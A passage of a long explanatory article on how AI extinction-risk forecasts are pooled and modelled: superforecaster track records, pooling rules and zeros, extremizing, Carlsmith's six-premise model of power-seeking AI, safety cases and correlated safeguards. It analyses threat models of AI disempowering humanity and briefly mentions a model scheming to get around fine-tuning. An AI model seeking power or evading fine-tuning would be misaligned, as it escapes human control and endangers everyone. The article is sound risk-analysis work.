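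The AI surprises are stronger evidence than a search like this would usually produce, because so many of the forecasts erred in the same direction. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July. Alexander considers AI an anomaly, where methods that work well in other fields keep producing forecasts that are too slow, although he notes that some experts deny there is a problem.

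Superforecasters seem to have underestimated how fast AI capabilities would improve, and their next forecasts on that subject will probably be too low unless they have adjusted. That doesn't mean their 0.38% for extinction is too low by the same factor. Faster progress is a reason to raise the number because it leaves less time to prepare, but extinction also depends on whether people can control the systems and on what happens if they can't. None of the resolved questions tested either of those.

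The next batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, to which the superforecasters gave a probability of 1% and the experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by a factor of nine, but a no would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09.

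## What one zero does to a pooled forecast

Analysts can't tell from track records whose extinction forecasts to trust, so they often combine everyone's probabilities into a single number. Forecasters call this pooling, and it usually improves accuracy. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that in the 2022 tournament, taking the median of participants' short-term forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts. But different pooling methods can give very different answers when some forecasts are zero or close to it.

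### Four pooling rules

Suppose four people put the probability of a catastrophe at 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0. The arithmetic mean of their forecasts is 2.8%. The median, which is halfway between the two middle forecasts, is 0.55%.

The geometric mean of *n* probabilities is the *n*th root of their product. One flaw of pooling forecasts this way is that the results for an event happening and not happening may not add up to 100%. If two people give an event 10% and 90%, the geometric mean is 30%. Their probabilities that it won't happen are 90% and 10%, so that geometric mean is also 30%, and the two results add up to only 60%.

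The geometric mean of odds avoids this by converting each probability to odds before multiplying:

*pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)¹ᐟⁿ*

Forecasts of 10% and 90% have odds of 1/9 and 9, so the pooled odds are 1 and the pooled probability is 50%. Averaging the log-odds gives the same result, which is why statisticians call this method logarithmic pooling.

Both geometric means are zero for the four forecasts, because multiplying by zero gives zero. They would still be zero if a thousand more people joined the group and all said 50%. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this the "veto effect" and describes it as a way for each member of a group to block outcomes they detest. That may suit a group choosing what to do, but forecasting a zero chance of extinction doesn't prevent it. A forecast of 100% has infinite odds, so pooling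 by the geometric mean of odds gives 100%. If the group has forecasts of both 0% and 100%, that mean is undefined.

### Why some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds

Despite the problem with zeros, many people who have compared these rules recommend the geometric mean of odds because it responds to differences between small probabilities. If an outsider gives an event 10% and a well-informed insider gives it 1 in 1,000, the arithmetic mean is about 5% and the geometric mean of odds gives 1.04%. If the insider had said 1 in 10,000, the arithmetic mean would still be about 5%, but the geometric mean of odds would give 0.33%.

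This pooling rule can also be understood as averaging the forecasters' evidence. Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), shows that if the forecasters all started from the same probability, the pooled forecast is what someone starting there would believe after seeing evidence of average strength. New evidence that multiplies everyone's odds by ten also multiplies the pooled odds by ten, so the result is the same whether people update before or after pooling. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) calls this the most natural rule with that property. Critics reply that new evidence should also change how much weight each forecaster gets, since some will have anticipated it better than others.

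On 847 resolved Metaculus questions, with recent forecasts weighted more heavily, the geometric mean of odds had an average log score of 0.370, compared with 0.380 for the median and 0.392 for the arithmetic mean (lower is better). Every forecast was recorded as a whole percentage from 1% to 99%, so these results don't show which rule works best below 1%.

### The case for averaging probabilities

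*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean, partly because it limits the damage from an unreliable forecaster. In a group of 100, one person can move the arithmetic mean by at most one percentage point. Log odds are unbounded, so the same person can move the average log odds as far as they like by giving a probability closer to zero.

An extreme probability doesn't always reflect strong evidence. Someone who knows nothing about a coin gives any particular sequence of 20 tosses a probability of about 1 in a million. Giving one sequence 10% would be less extreme, but it would imply remarkable knowledge about the tosses.

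When there are more than two outcomes, the geometric mean of odds can also give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three things must happen, and three experts each give 50% to a different one and 25% to each of the others. Pooling the forecasts separately for each outcome gives each a probability of about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%.

The arithmetic mean is the right rule if one of the forecasters has a good model and nobody knows which. If each of the four people in the example is equally likely to be that person, the probability of catastrophe is at least 2.5%, because the 10% forecaster alone contributes that much. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, that is 200 million expected deaths. It would be strange for a government to stop worrying because one of the other three lowered their forecast from 0.1% to zero.

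But the arithmetic mean has the opposite weakness, because the highest forecast largely determines it. In the example, that forecast accounts for 90% of the total. If that person had said 20%, the mean would have been 5.3%. If the people who said 1% and 0.1% had both said zero, the mean would have dropped only to 2.5%.

A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* illustrates this with a lottery. Nine people put a ticket's chance of winning at 1 in 100 million and a tenth puts it at 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which makes the ticket look like a bargain, while the geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 20 million. Another commenter replies with a case in which the tenth person is right. Ten people estimate the chance that someone will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine base their estimates on the sequence's length and say about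 1 in 100 million. The tenth looks the sequence up, finds it in every known variant of the COVID-19 virus, and says 1 in 10. The forecasts are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only the forecasts can be right in both.

Much of the disagreement about AI seems to be between rival models. Field's two clusters of experts see future AI as either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent, and they don't seem to differ merely in how much of the same evidence they have seen. This favours averaging their probabilities, but the result then depends mainly on how much weight each camp gets, and the number of people from each camp who entered a tournament is a poor basis for those weights.

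The choice between the rules can change the headline figure. *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast?* points out that in the survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, the same answers gave a median probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

### Choosing a floor

An analyst who wants to keep the geometric mean of odds has to handle the zeros, for example by replacing them with a floor (a smallest allowed probability) or by dropping them. The table shows the effect of each method on the forecasts of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.

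| Treatment of the zero | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | 2.8% | 0.55% | 0 |
| Floor of 1 in a million | 2.8% | 0.55% | 0.10% |
| Floor of 1 in a billion | 2.8% | 0.55% | 0.018% |
| Floor of 1 in a trillion | 2.8% | 0.55% | 0.0033% |
| Drop it | 3.7% | 1% | 1.0% |

Lowering the floor by a factor of 1,000 divides the pooled odds by about 5.6, the fourth root of 1,000. None of the four forecasters mentioned a million, a billion or a trillion, so the last column depends heavily on a number the analyst made up.

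A near-certain forecast of disaster causes the same problem. Suppose the fourth person is Yampolskiy instead of someone who says zero. His published estimates range from 99% to 99.999999%. The geometric mean of odds is about 9% with the lowest estimate and about 77% with the highest, while the arithmetic mean is close to 28% with either. An analyst who raises zeros to a minimum value should therefore also cap high forecasts at the same distance from 100%.

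The floor has to apply to tiny nonzero forecasts as well. If an analyst raises zeros to 1 in a million but leaves a forecast of 1 in a billion alone, the person who said zero is now counted as giving a probability a thousand times higher than the person who said 1 in a billion. Asking forecasters what they meant by zero is better than applying a floor, since some people use zero for anything that rounds down to it.

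### The zeros in the 2022 tournament

In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, Grilo (2024) counted the forecasts of exactly zero on four questions about extinction by 2100. He converted each forecast into the constant annual risk that would produce it over 78 years, then pooled the annual risks, leaving out the zeros.

| Cause of extinction | Forecasts | Zeros | Zeros from superforecasters | Mean annual risk | Median annual risk | Geometric mean of odds, annual |
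|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 157 | 5 | 5 | 0.165% | 0.029% | 0.014% |
| AI | 163 | 7 | 6 | 0.120% | 0.013% | 0.0055% |
| Nuclear weapons | 161 | 10 | 8 | 0.021% | 0.0013% | 0.0009% |
| Natural causes other than pathogens | 159 | 9 | 6 | 0.0084% | 0.00006% | 0.00005% |

Surprisingly, most of the zeros came from superforecasters, including all five for human extinction from any cause.

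Grilo dropped the zeros because nobody can be infinitely confident that humanity will survive. He also supposed that the forecasters who answered zero meant the risk was astronomically low. If he is right, dropping their answers is a mistake, because their opinion should pull the pooled forecast down.

With a geometric mean of odds, dropping a zero has the same effect as replacing it with the pooled forecast of everyone else. For AI, this treats the seven people who said zero as if each had said 0.0055% a year, or about 0.43% by 2100. Dropping zeros also gives superforecasters less weight, although they were the more sceptical group. The lowest nonzero forecast for AI was 1 in 100 billion, and if that person had entered zero instead, the pooled risk would have gone up. An analyst who drops zeros should have some reason to think they are typing errors or stand for "no answer".

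The choice matters less here than in the four-person example, because only seven of the 163 forecasts were zeros. Replacing them with 1 in a million by 2100 would lower the pooled risk over the whole period from about 0.43% to 0.30%, and replacing them with 1 in a billion would lower it to about 0.22%. Keeping them at zero would make the pooled risk zero. The median would hardly move in any of these cases, which is a good reason to report it, but it also wouldn't move if every forecast above it rose to 100%.

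The pooling rule made a bigger difference. The arithmetic mean of the annual risks was about 22 times the geometric mean of odds for AI, and 179 times for natural causes. Individuals differed from each other by far more than that. Even without the zeros, the annual AI risk at the 95th percentile was 489,000 times the risk at the 5th.

Much of that disagreement was between people within the same group. The highest superforecaster estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one, while the AI experts' median was only about eight times the superforecasters'. Most AI experts' answers were between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty, and two were far lower. The medians were further apart for extinction by 2030, where the AI experts' 0.02% was about 200 times the superforecasters' figure. A statement such as "superforecasters think the risk is 0.38%" therefore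 describes the middle of a very wide range, and few superforecasters may hold that view.

### Pushing the pooled forecast further

Some analysts also extremize the pooled forecast, which means moving it closer to 0 or 1. They usually raise the pooled odds to a power *d* greater than 1, which multiplies the log-odds by *d*, as in the recalibration of AI forecasts.

Extremizing makes sense when forecasters have independent information. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two people who start at 50%, find separate evidence against a claim, and both move to 25%. Each person's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1/3. Combined, the two pieces of evidence bring the odds to 1 to 9, so someone who had both would say 10%, which is lower than either forecast. If the two people had started at 10% and risen to 25%, the combined evidence would justify 50%.

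The adjustment should therefore move the forecast away from people's starting point, which isn't always towards the nearer end of the scale. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021), Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden give an example in which economic growth has historically averaged 3% and three forecasts are 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%. The forecasts average 1.3%, so extremizing would move the estimate further below 3%. Their analysis supports multiplying the distance from the starting point by about 1.73 for a large group, as long as each additional forecast adds less information than the one before.

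Nobody knows what the starting probability of extinction from AI should be. Suppose two people with independent evidence each give it a probability of 1%. If they both started at 50%, which is the standard formula's implicit starting point, their combined evidence implies about 0.01%. If they both started at 1 in a million, it implies about 99%.

The forecasts' independence is also doubtful. The tournament's participants read the same background material and spent months debating in teams, and much of the public argument about AI risk goes back to a few books and papers.

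Analysts usually choose *d* by checking which value would have improved past forecasts. Ville Satopää and colleagues did this in 2014 with about 1,300 forecasters and 69 geopolitical questions, and found that the best value was between 1.2 and 3.9. Applying that range to the 1.0% left after dropping the zero from the four forecasts gives anything from 0.5% to about 1 in 60 million.

Even with plenty of resolved questions, the right value of *d* is hard to know in advance. On the 847 Metaculus questions, a *d* of 2.5 worsened the log score of the geometric mean of odds from 0.370 to 0.386. On a slightly larger set, a *d* of 1.55 improved it to 0.350, but the analyst picked that value after seeing the outcomes. Metaculus forecasters were also much more underconfident before 2020 than afterwards, so a correction that suited the old forecasts could make new ones too extreme.

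Guthrie and Franck (2024), in *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions*, offer a more careful way of making an individual forecaster's predictions bolder. The user sets a minimum probability that the adjusted predictions are well calibrated, and the method spreads them out as far as that minimum allows. For one set of ice hockey predictions, lowering the minimum from 99% to 95% widened the range from 26%–78% to 10%–91%. The calculation needs a record of outcomes, in this case which teams won. No such record exists for forecasts of human extinction, so an analyst who extremizes them cannot check whether the adjustment has gone too far.

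### What to publish with a pooled forecast

Readers can check these choices if they have the individual answers. Grilo could find the zeros only because the Forecasting Research Institute had released the tournament's data. A report that pools near-certain probabilities should include every answer as the forecaster gave it, without names if necessary, along with each forecaster's group. It should also give the number of exact zeros and ones, the floor and ceiling, and the reason for choosing that floor and ceiling. If the analyst extremized the result, it should also include the unadjusted number.

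It should also give the result under at least two pooling rules, including the arithmetic mean, because under that rule a near-zero forecast can't cancel out a high one. For the four forecasts in the example, it would print 2.8% next to 0.10% and note that the second number assumes a floor of 1 in a million and would be 0.018% with a floor of 1 in a billion.

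## How extreme inputs spread through a model built from premises

Many estimates of AI risk come from listing the premises that a catastrophe depends on, giving each one a probability and combining the probabilities by arithmetic. One near-certain probability can make the result near-certain too, depending on the rule used to combine them.

### "And", "or" and mixtures

If an outcome requires every premise to be true, its probability is a product:

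*P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)*

Halving one input halves the product, which can't be higher than the lowest input. An input of zero makes the product zero, and an input of 1 has no effect, as if nobody had listed that premise.

If any one of several independent premises would be enough, the probability is 1 minus the chance that all of them are false:

*P(A or B or C) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))*

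In this case an input of 1 makes the result 1, and an input of zero has no effect.

A mixture is a weighted average over scenarios that exclude each other and cover every possibility. Each weight *w* is the probability of that scenario:

*P(outcome) = w₁ × P(outcome in scenario 1) + w₂ × P(outcome in scenario 2) + …*

A zero for one scenario removes only that scenario's share of the total. In the table, three inputs start at 50% and one of them changes.

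| Rule | All three at 50% | One lowered to 0.1% | One raised to 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "And" | 12.5% | 0.025% | 25.0% |
| "Or" | 87.5% | 75.0% | 99.975% |
| Mixture with equal weights | 50% | 33.4% | 66.6% |

If a catastrophe needs six premises to be true, a forecaster who is nearly sure that one is false can be nearly sure of safety, but a forecaster who is nearly sure of disaster must be nearly sure that all six are true. If the six are equally likely, each must have a probability of about 99.83% for the catastrophe to reach 99%. To reach Yampolskiy's highest published figure, 99.999999%, the forecaster could allow each premise only about a 1 in 600 million chance of being false. A catastrophe might not need all six premises, so this doesn't favour optimists in general.

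### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known model of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. The report estimates the probability that certain AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. These systems make plans, understand how power would help them carry out those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or military strategy. The report gives each premise a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

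| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Total if this premise alone were 0.1% | Total if this premise alone were 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 0.008% | 7.9% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 0.006% | 6.4% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 0.013% | 12.8% |
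| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 0.008% | 7.9% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 0.013% | 12.8% |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 0.005% | 5.4% |

The product of the six probabilities is about 5%. Lowering the third from 40% to 0.1% divides the product by 400, while raising it to 100% multiplies the product by only 2.5. If every premise had a probability of 95%, the product would be about 74%.

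Someone could therefore agree with Carlsmith on five premises and still reach LeCun's "less than 0.01%" by putting the third below about 1 in 1,300. They would disagree only about how hard it is to build AI that doesn't seek power. Carlsmith gave that premise 40% because the difficulty was hard to judge, and thought that selecting strongly against visible power-seeking during training might help a lot. To justify 1 in 1,300, someone would need evidence that this selection would almost certainly help a lot.

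Carlsmith called the 5% a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises were false. For example, someone might accidentally release a dangerous system that didn't look attractive to use. That possibility might add one or two percentage points. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

### What outside reviewers put into the model

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the report and give their own probabilities. Twelve reviewers' totals range from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. These two reviewers' odds differ by a factor of about 17 million. The median total is just under 3%.

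In a later exercise, the forecasting company Good Judgment had superforecasters study the report and discuss it as a team. The table shows their final medians, from May 2023, alongside some individual reviewers' answers.

| | Thorstad | Garfinkel | Superforecasters | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible by 2070 | 75% | 30% | 80% | 65% | 77% | 85% |
| 2. Incentives | 20% | 80% | 90% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
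| 3. Hard to make safe | 0.1% | 15% | 58% | 40% | 75% | 90% |
| 4. $1 trillion of damage | 30% | 50% | 25% | 65% | 90% | 95% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 0.5% | 30% | 5% | 40% | 95% | 95% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 98% | 75% | 40% | 95% | 98% | 100% |
| Product of the six | 0.00002% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 5% | 44% | 69% |
| Stated total | 0.00002% | 0.4% | 1% | 5% | 65% | over 77% |

Two of Thorstad's inputs account for most of the difference between Thorstad's total and Carlsmith's. If Thorstad had used Carlsmith's 40% for the third and fifth premises and kept the other four numbers, the total would have been about 0.7%, close to Ben Garfinkel's. Thorstad doubted that AI could disempower humanity permanently and wanted a stronger argument that AI systems would seek power at all. Both doubts are reasonable, but a reader checking the total should ask why they justify 0.1% and 0.5% instead of, say, 5%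 and 10%, which would make the total 1,000 times larger.

Small recording errors can have similarly large effects. The summary of the reviews leaves unclear whether one anonymous computer scientist put the first premise above 99% or above 0.99%. In the superforecaster data, several answers from one person first appeared as 0.01%, although Carlsmith thought the written review supported entries such as "less than 0.5%" or no answer. Entering 0.01% for someone who meant 0.5% divides that person's overall probability by 50, and doing so for two premises divides it by 2,500.

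Rounding an input up to 100% changes the product much less than rounding a small one down to zero. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares chose the six numbers quickly and to the nearest 5%, so each of the two 100% inputs could stand for anything above 97.5%. Replacing both with 97.5% lowers the product only from 69% to 66%. Rounding one small input down to zero would have made the product zero.

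The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much more optimistic about the last three. Their 40% for the sixth premise is partly a moral judgement about how bad it would be for AI to take power from humans. Replacing it with 95% would raise the product of their six probabilities from 0.2% to 0.5%. Carlsmith changed his estimate only slightly in response to the exercise, because he didn't find the written arguments very persuasive and was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on long-range questions.

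### Whether long chains push estimates down

The superforecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Soares all gave totals higher than the product of their premises' probabilities. Yudkowsky argues in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that such products are often too low. His example is a 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each one 50%. The product is 1 in 64, and Silver put Trump's chance at 2%. After Trump passed four stages, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

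Yudkowsky lists three mistakes that can make the product of several stage probabilities too low. When people estimate a stage, they forget to assume that all the earlier stages have already happened, or they assume it but don't adjust their estimate enough. They overlook other routes to the outcome. They also prefer moderate probabilities, so adding stages can push the product as low as anyone likes. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that people who have read about overconfidence are especially at risk, because they consider a number like 90% reckless even when it is right.

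Failing to update on earlier premises can cause a large error. Suppose there is a 20% chance that governments and companies will handle AI badly in general. If they do, each of six premises has a 95% chance of being true, and otherwise each has a 40% chance. Someone who considers any premise on its own should give it 51%, and multiplying six of those gives 1.8%. But the correct probability that all six are true is about 15%, nearly all of it from the case in which governments and companies handle AI badly. If the first five premises turn out to be true, that case becomes very probable, so the sixth premise should get about 92%.

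Soares suspects that this happened in Carlsmith's report. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. But the report also has a three-premise version, with inputs of 65%, 35% and 20%, whose product is about 5% too. If the low result came from the number of steps, the shorter version should have come out several times higher. This is a weak test, because Carlsmith deliberately made the two versions consistent.

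In reply to the general objection, Carlsmith points out that a direct estimate can hide the same premises. If someone simply says "10%", the outcome still requires that dangerous AI is possible, that people build it and that attempts to control it fail, but nobody can see what probability they gave to each step. Some outcomes do require many things to happen, and a long chain of premises is not a reason to raise their probability. Replying to Soares, Carlsmith gives the example of winning the lottery and soon afterwards being hit by lightning while a shark is eating you.

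The same dispute arose over Jeff Kaufman's roughly 30-step breakdown of cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them. Yudkowsky called the breakdown a ridiculous example of the fallacy. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman accepted that Yudkowsky had described a real way to get a prediction wrong. Some commenters on Yudkowsky's post thought Kaufman hadn't made the mistakes Yudkowsky described, and one recalled that top forecasters in a tournament used this kind of breakdown all the time. Another replied that updating properly at every step would be very hard. If cryonics organisations beat the odds on the early steps, that may be because cryonics has become popular, which would also make the later steps more probable.

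Yudkowsky chose the example of Trump's nomination when Silver's forecast was already failing, so it can't show how common the problem is. But a reviewer can still use the objection to check a late premise that has a moderate probability. Its author should be able to describe a world in which all the earlier premises came true and explain why the late one is still in doubt there.

Breaking an argument into parts can also push estimates up. Someone who lists ten independent ways for AI to destroy humanity and gives each one 10% will get a combined probability of 65%, or 88% with twenty ways. Few people have evidence for twenty separate 10% estimates, though each may look modest.

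Soares also objects that Carlsmith split catastrophe into steps but not survival. One could say that survival requires three conditions: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions would give only a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares offers the numbers as an illustration, and Carlsmith replies that people might survive without meeting all three conditions. Multiplying probabilities this way is valid only if every step is necessary, whether the outcome is survival or disaster.

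### A model with two routes to disaster

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, deal with the problem of overlooked routes by including two of them. In their model, transformative AI arrives with probability *p₁* and takes over the main decisions with probability *p₂*. It may then have harmful goals from the start (*p₃*), or it may have good goals at first that later go wrong and that it won't correct (*p₄*):

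*p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄*

Setting *p₃* to zero closes only one route, so the result is still *p₁ × p₂ × p₄*. Setting *p₂* to zero closes both.

Growiec and Prettner made up inputs that roughly reproduce well-known people's published totals, and they warn readers not to attribute the inputs to them. To match LeCun's number, they set *p₁* at 50% and the other three at 1%, for a total of 0.01%. Raising *p₃* alone to 50% would multiply the total by 25, and raising *p₂* alone to 50% would multiply it by 50. To match Yudkowsky's, they set *p₁* at 95% and both *p₂* and *p₃* at exactly 100%. The total then equals the probability that transformative AI arrives, so someone who used those inputs could learn a great deal about how to control AI without changing their estimate.

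### Safeguards that fail together

Multiplying probabilities gives the smallest results when people treat separate safeguards as independent. Suppose an AI company has six safeguards, each of which fails 1 time in 1,000, and a disaster happens only if all six fail at once. If the failures are independent, the probability of disaster is (1/1,000)⁶, or 10⁻¹⁸.

Now suppose that some shared cause, such as a stolen administrator password, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of disabling all six. Nine out of ten failures of any one safeguard still have nothing to do with the password. But the probability of disaster is now about 1 in 10,000, which is 100 trillion times higher than 10⁻¹⁸. In general, if *c* is the probability of the shared cause and *q* is the probability that a safeguard fails without it, then:

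*P(all six fail) = c + (1 − c) × q⁶*

Here *q⁶* is so small that only *c* matters. Making every safeguard a thousand times more reliable against ordinary failures, or adding a seventh that depends on the same password, would leave the risk at 1 in 10,000. Adding a safeguard that doesn't depend on the password would help much more.

If we know only that each of six safeguards fails 1 time in 1,000, the probability that all six fail together could be anything from zero to 1 in 1,000. Any claim that the probability is below 1 in 1,000 therefore needs evidence about how the failures are related, which testing the safeguards one at a time doesn't provide.

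### Confidence in safety cases

Some AI developers have begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe. These arguments are also chains of premises. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines part of a published template for arguing that an AI system can't meaningfully help cyberattackers. In this part, the developer claims that it would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. That requires detecting the attack within one day, revising the safety case within another five, and shutting the system down within one more.

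For illustration, Barrett and colleagues gave these three steps probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%. They also gave probabilities to four supporting claims, such as that the evidence really bears on the step it is meant to support. Multiplying all seven gave about 20% confidence in the seven-day claim. They then tried a more cautious method, which subtracts the doubt about every component from 1:

*confidence ≥ 1 − (doubt₁ + doubt₂ + … + doubt₇)*

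The result was negative, so they rounded it up to zero. This method gives the lowest confidence consistent with the seven numbers, no matter how the claims depend on each other.

To reach 95% confidence in the seven-day claim by either method, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven components. If one component were at 95%, the other six would have to be at exactly 100%, which Barrett and colleagues consider practically impossible. A full safety case has many more components, and 95% may still be too low for a system that could cause a catastrophe.

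The three steps of the seven-day plan also aren't independent. Barrett and colleagues note that the same budget, staff and research may support all of them. A developer that can detect attacks quickly is probably also better at shutting the system down quickly, so the true probability that all three steps succeed, as the plan requires, may be higher than the product of their separate probabilities. Dependence between the six safeguards instead makes a disaster more probable, because a shared cause could make all six fail together.

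Soares describes how the long chain of premises in Carlsmith's report makes catastrophe look less probable. In a safety case, each added claim makes the system look less safe, so a developer who spells out more assumptions can end up with less confidence than one who wrote a vaguer case. The method's creators, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, allow assessors to correct for this by hand, but Barrett and colleagues point out that these corrections are subjective. Leaving an assumption out has the same effect on the arithmetic as giving it a probability of 1, so a reviewer should look for missing claims as well as overconfident ones.

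The template also includes the claim that the AI system "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks". Barrett and colleagues observe that a developer can choose between a strong claim like this one, which is hard to be confident in, and a weaker claim that is easier to support. For example, the developer could claim that the probability of damage above a certain amount is at most some stated percentage, which would let readers see how much risk the developer accepts.

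Barrett and colleagues had language models act as a panel of experts, to avoid relying on one person's opinion, and estimate the probability that each of eight objections to the template was correct. Seven of the estimates were between 62% and 73%, and the eighth, that a model might scheme to get around fine-tuning, was 19%. Ten runs gave similar answers, which shows that the method is repeatable but not that it is accurate. If the objections were independent, the chance that none of them was correct would be about 1 in 3,700. Developers could answer many of the objections with more work, so this isn't an estimate for a finished safety case.

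Developers can strengthen the case for a claim by giving separate arguments for it. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of failing, both fail only 1% of the time. But if both rely on the same test of the AI system, and that test has a 5% chance of being misleading, the chance that both fail is at least 5%.

### Slow and rapid AI progress

A forecaster who doesn't know how fast AI will improve can estimate the risk separately for each speed and then combine the estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) provides such estimates. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked its expert panel how likely AI was to kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, about the same threshold as in the 2022 tournament. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers by 2030. In the rapid scenario, it matches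 or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

The median expert gave a 0.08% chance of such a catastrophe by 2030 if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. For 2050 the figures were 1% and 5%, and for 2100 they were 2% and 10%. If these were the only two possible scenarios, the overall risk by 2030 would be:

*risk = w × 1% + (1 − w) × 0.08%*

where *w* is the probability of rapid progress.

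| Probability of rapid progress | Risk by 2030 | Risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08% | 2% |
| 1% | 0.089% | 2.1% |
| 10% | 0.17% | 2.8% |
| 25% | 0.31% | 4% |
| 50% | 0.54% | 6% |
| 100% | 1% | 10% |

A near-certain weight causes only a limited error here. Someone who wrongly rules out rapid progress still gets 0.08%, which is at most 12.5 times too low, while a zero in an "and" chain makes the result zero. But that person also overlooks a scenario that contributes more than half of the risk by 2030 once *w* is above about 7%.

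The mixture becomes much more sensitive to *w* if someone also puts the risk under slow progress at zero. The overall risk is then *w* × 1%, so a 1 in 1,000 probability of rapid progress gives an overall risk of 1 in 100,000, and a probability of zero gives no risk at all.

These totals are approximate, because a mixture of medians isn't the median of the experts' own mixtures. Suppose three experts answer as follows.

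| Expert | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Probability of rapid progress | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.08% | 0.1% | 50% | 0.09% |
| B | 0 | 1% | 5% | 0.05% |
| C | 2% | 10% | 50% | 6% |

Mixing the medians of the first three columns gives 0.54%, but the median of the experts' overall risks is 0.09%. An analyst with the individual answers should calculate each expert's total before taking the median. The Forecasting Research Institute did this for a related question, calculating what share of the total risk of a global catastrophe this century each respondent attributed to AI. The experts' median share was about 67% if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow.

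### Single numbers and distributions

In a Monte Carlo simulation, an analyst gives each premise a range of probabilities instead of a single number, draws one value at random from each range, combines them and repeats this thousands of times. Carlsmith tried a rough version. The total was about 1% with all the low inputs and about 40% with all the high ones. Random draws gave a somewhat narrower range, because all the low values or all the high values rarely come up together. Carlsmith warned that random draws miss some correlations.

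In *"Dissolving" AI Risk* (2022), Froolow applied this approach, borrowed from work on the Fermi paradox, to survey answers about Carlsmith's premises. Froolow summarised the simulated risks with the geometric mean of odds instead of the arithmetic mean and got a headline risk of about 1.6%.

The choice between mean and median can greatly change a model's estimate. Suppose a catastrophe requires four premises to hold, and each has a true probability of either 10% or 90%, with both equally likely. The mean for each premise is 50%, so multiplying the four means gives 6.25%. A simulation that draws the four probabilities independently also has a mean of 6.25%, but its median is only 0.81%. About one run in 16 draws 90% for all four premises, which gives a risk of 66%, and these runs account for about two thirds of the mean.

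Replacing single numbers with ranges therefore doesn't lower the expected risk if the inputs are independent and the single numbers were already averages. Someone deciding how much to spend on prevention should use the 6.25%. The median is still worth reporting, because readers can then see that the risk is below 1% in most simulated cases and very high in a few. Research that could show which case is real would be valuable.

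Correlation between the premises changes the average risk. If the four premises are equally likely to be all at 10% or all at 90%, perhaps because they all depend on how competent governments are, the average risk rises from 6.25% to 33%.

Ranges also make it harder to enter a tiny number without thinking about the alternatives. Someone might put Carlsmith's third premise at 0.1% but see a 10% chance that the right figure is 40%. Their average for that premise is about 4.1%. With the other five inputs unchanged, the overall probability is 0.53%, about 40 times the result of entering 0.1% alone.

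### Quantitative models of AI misuse

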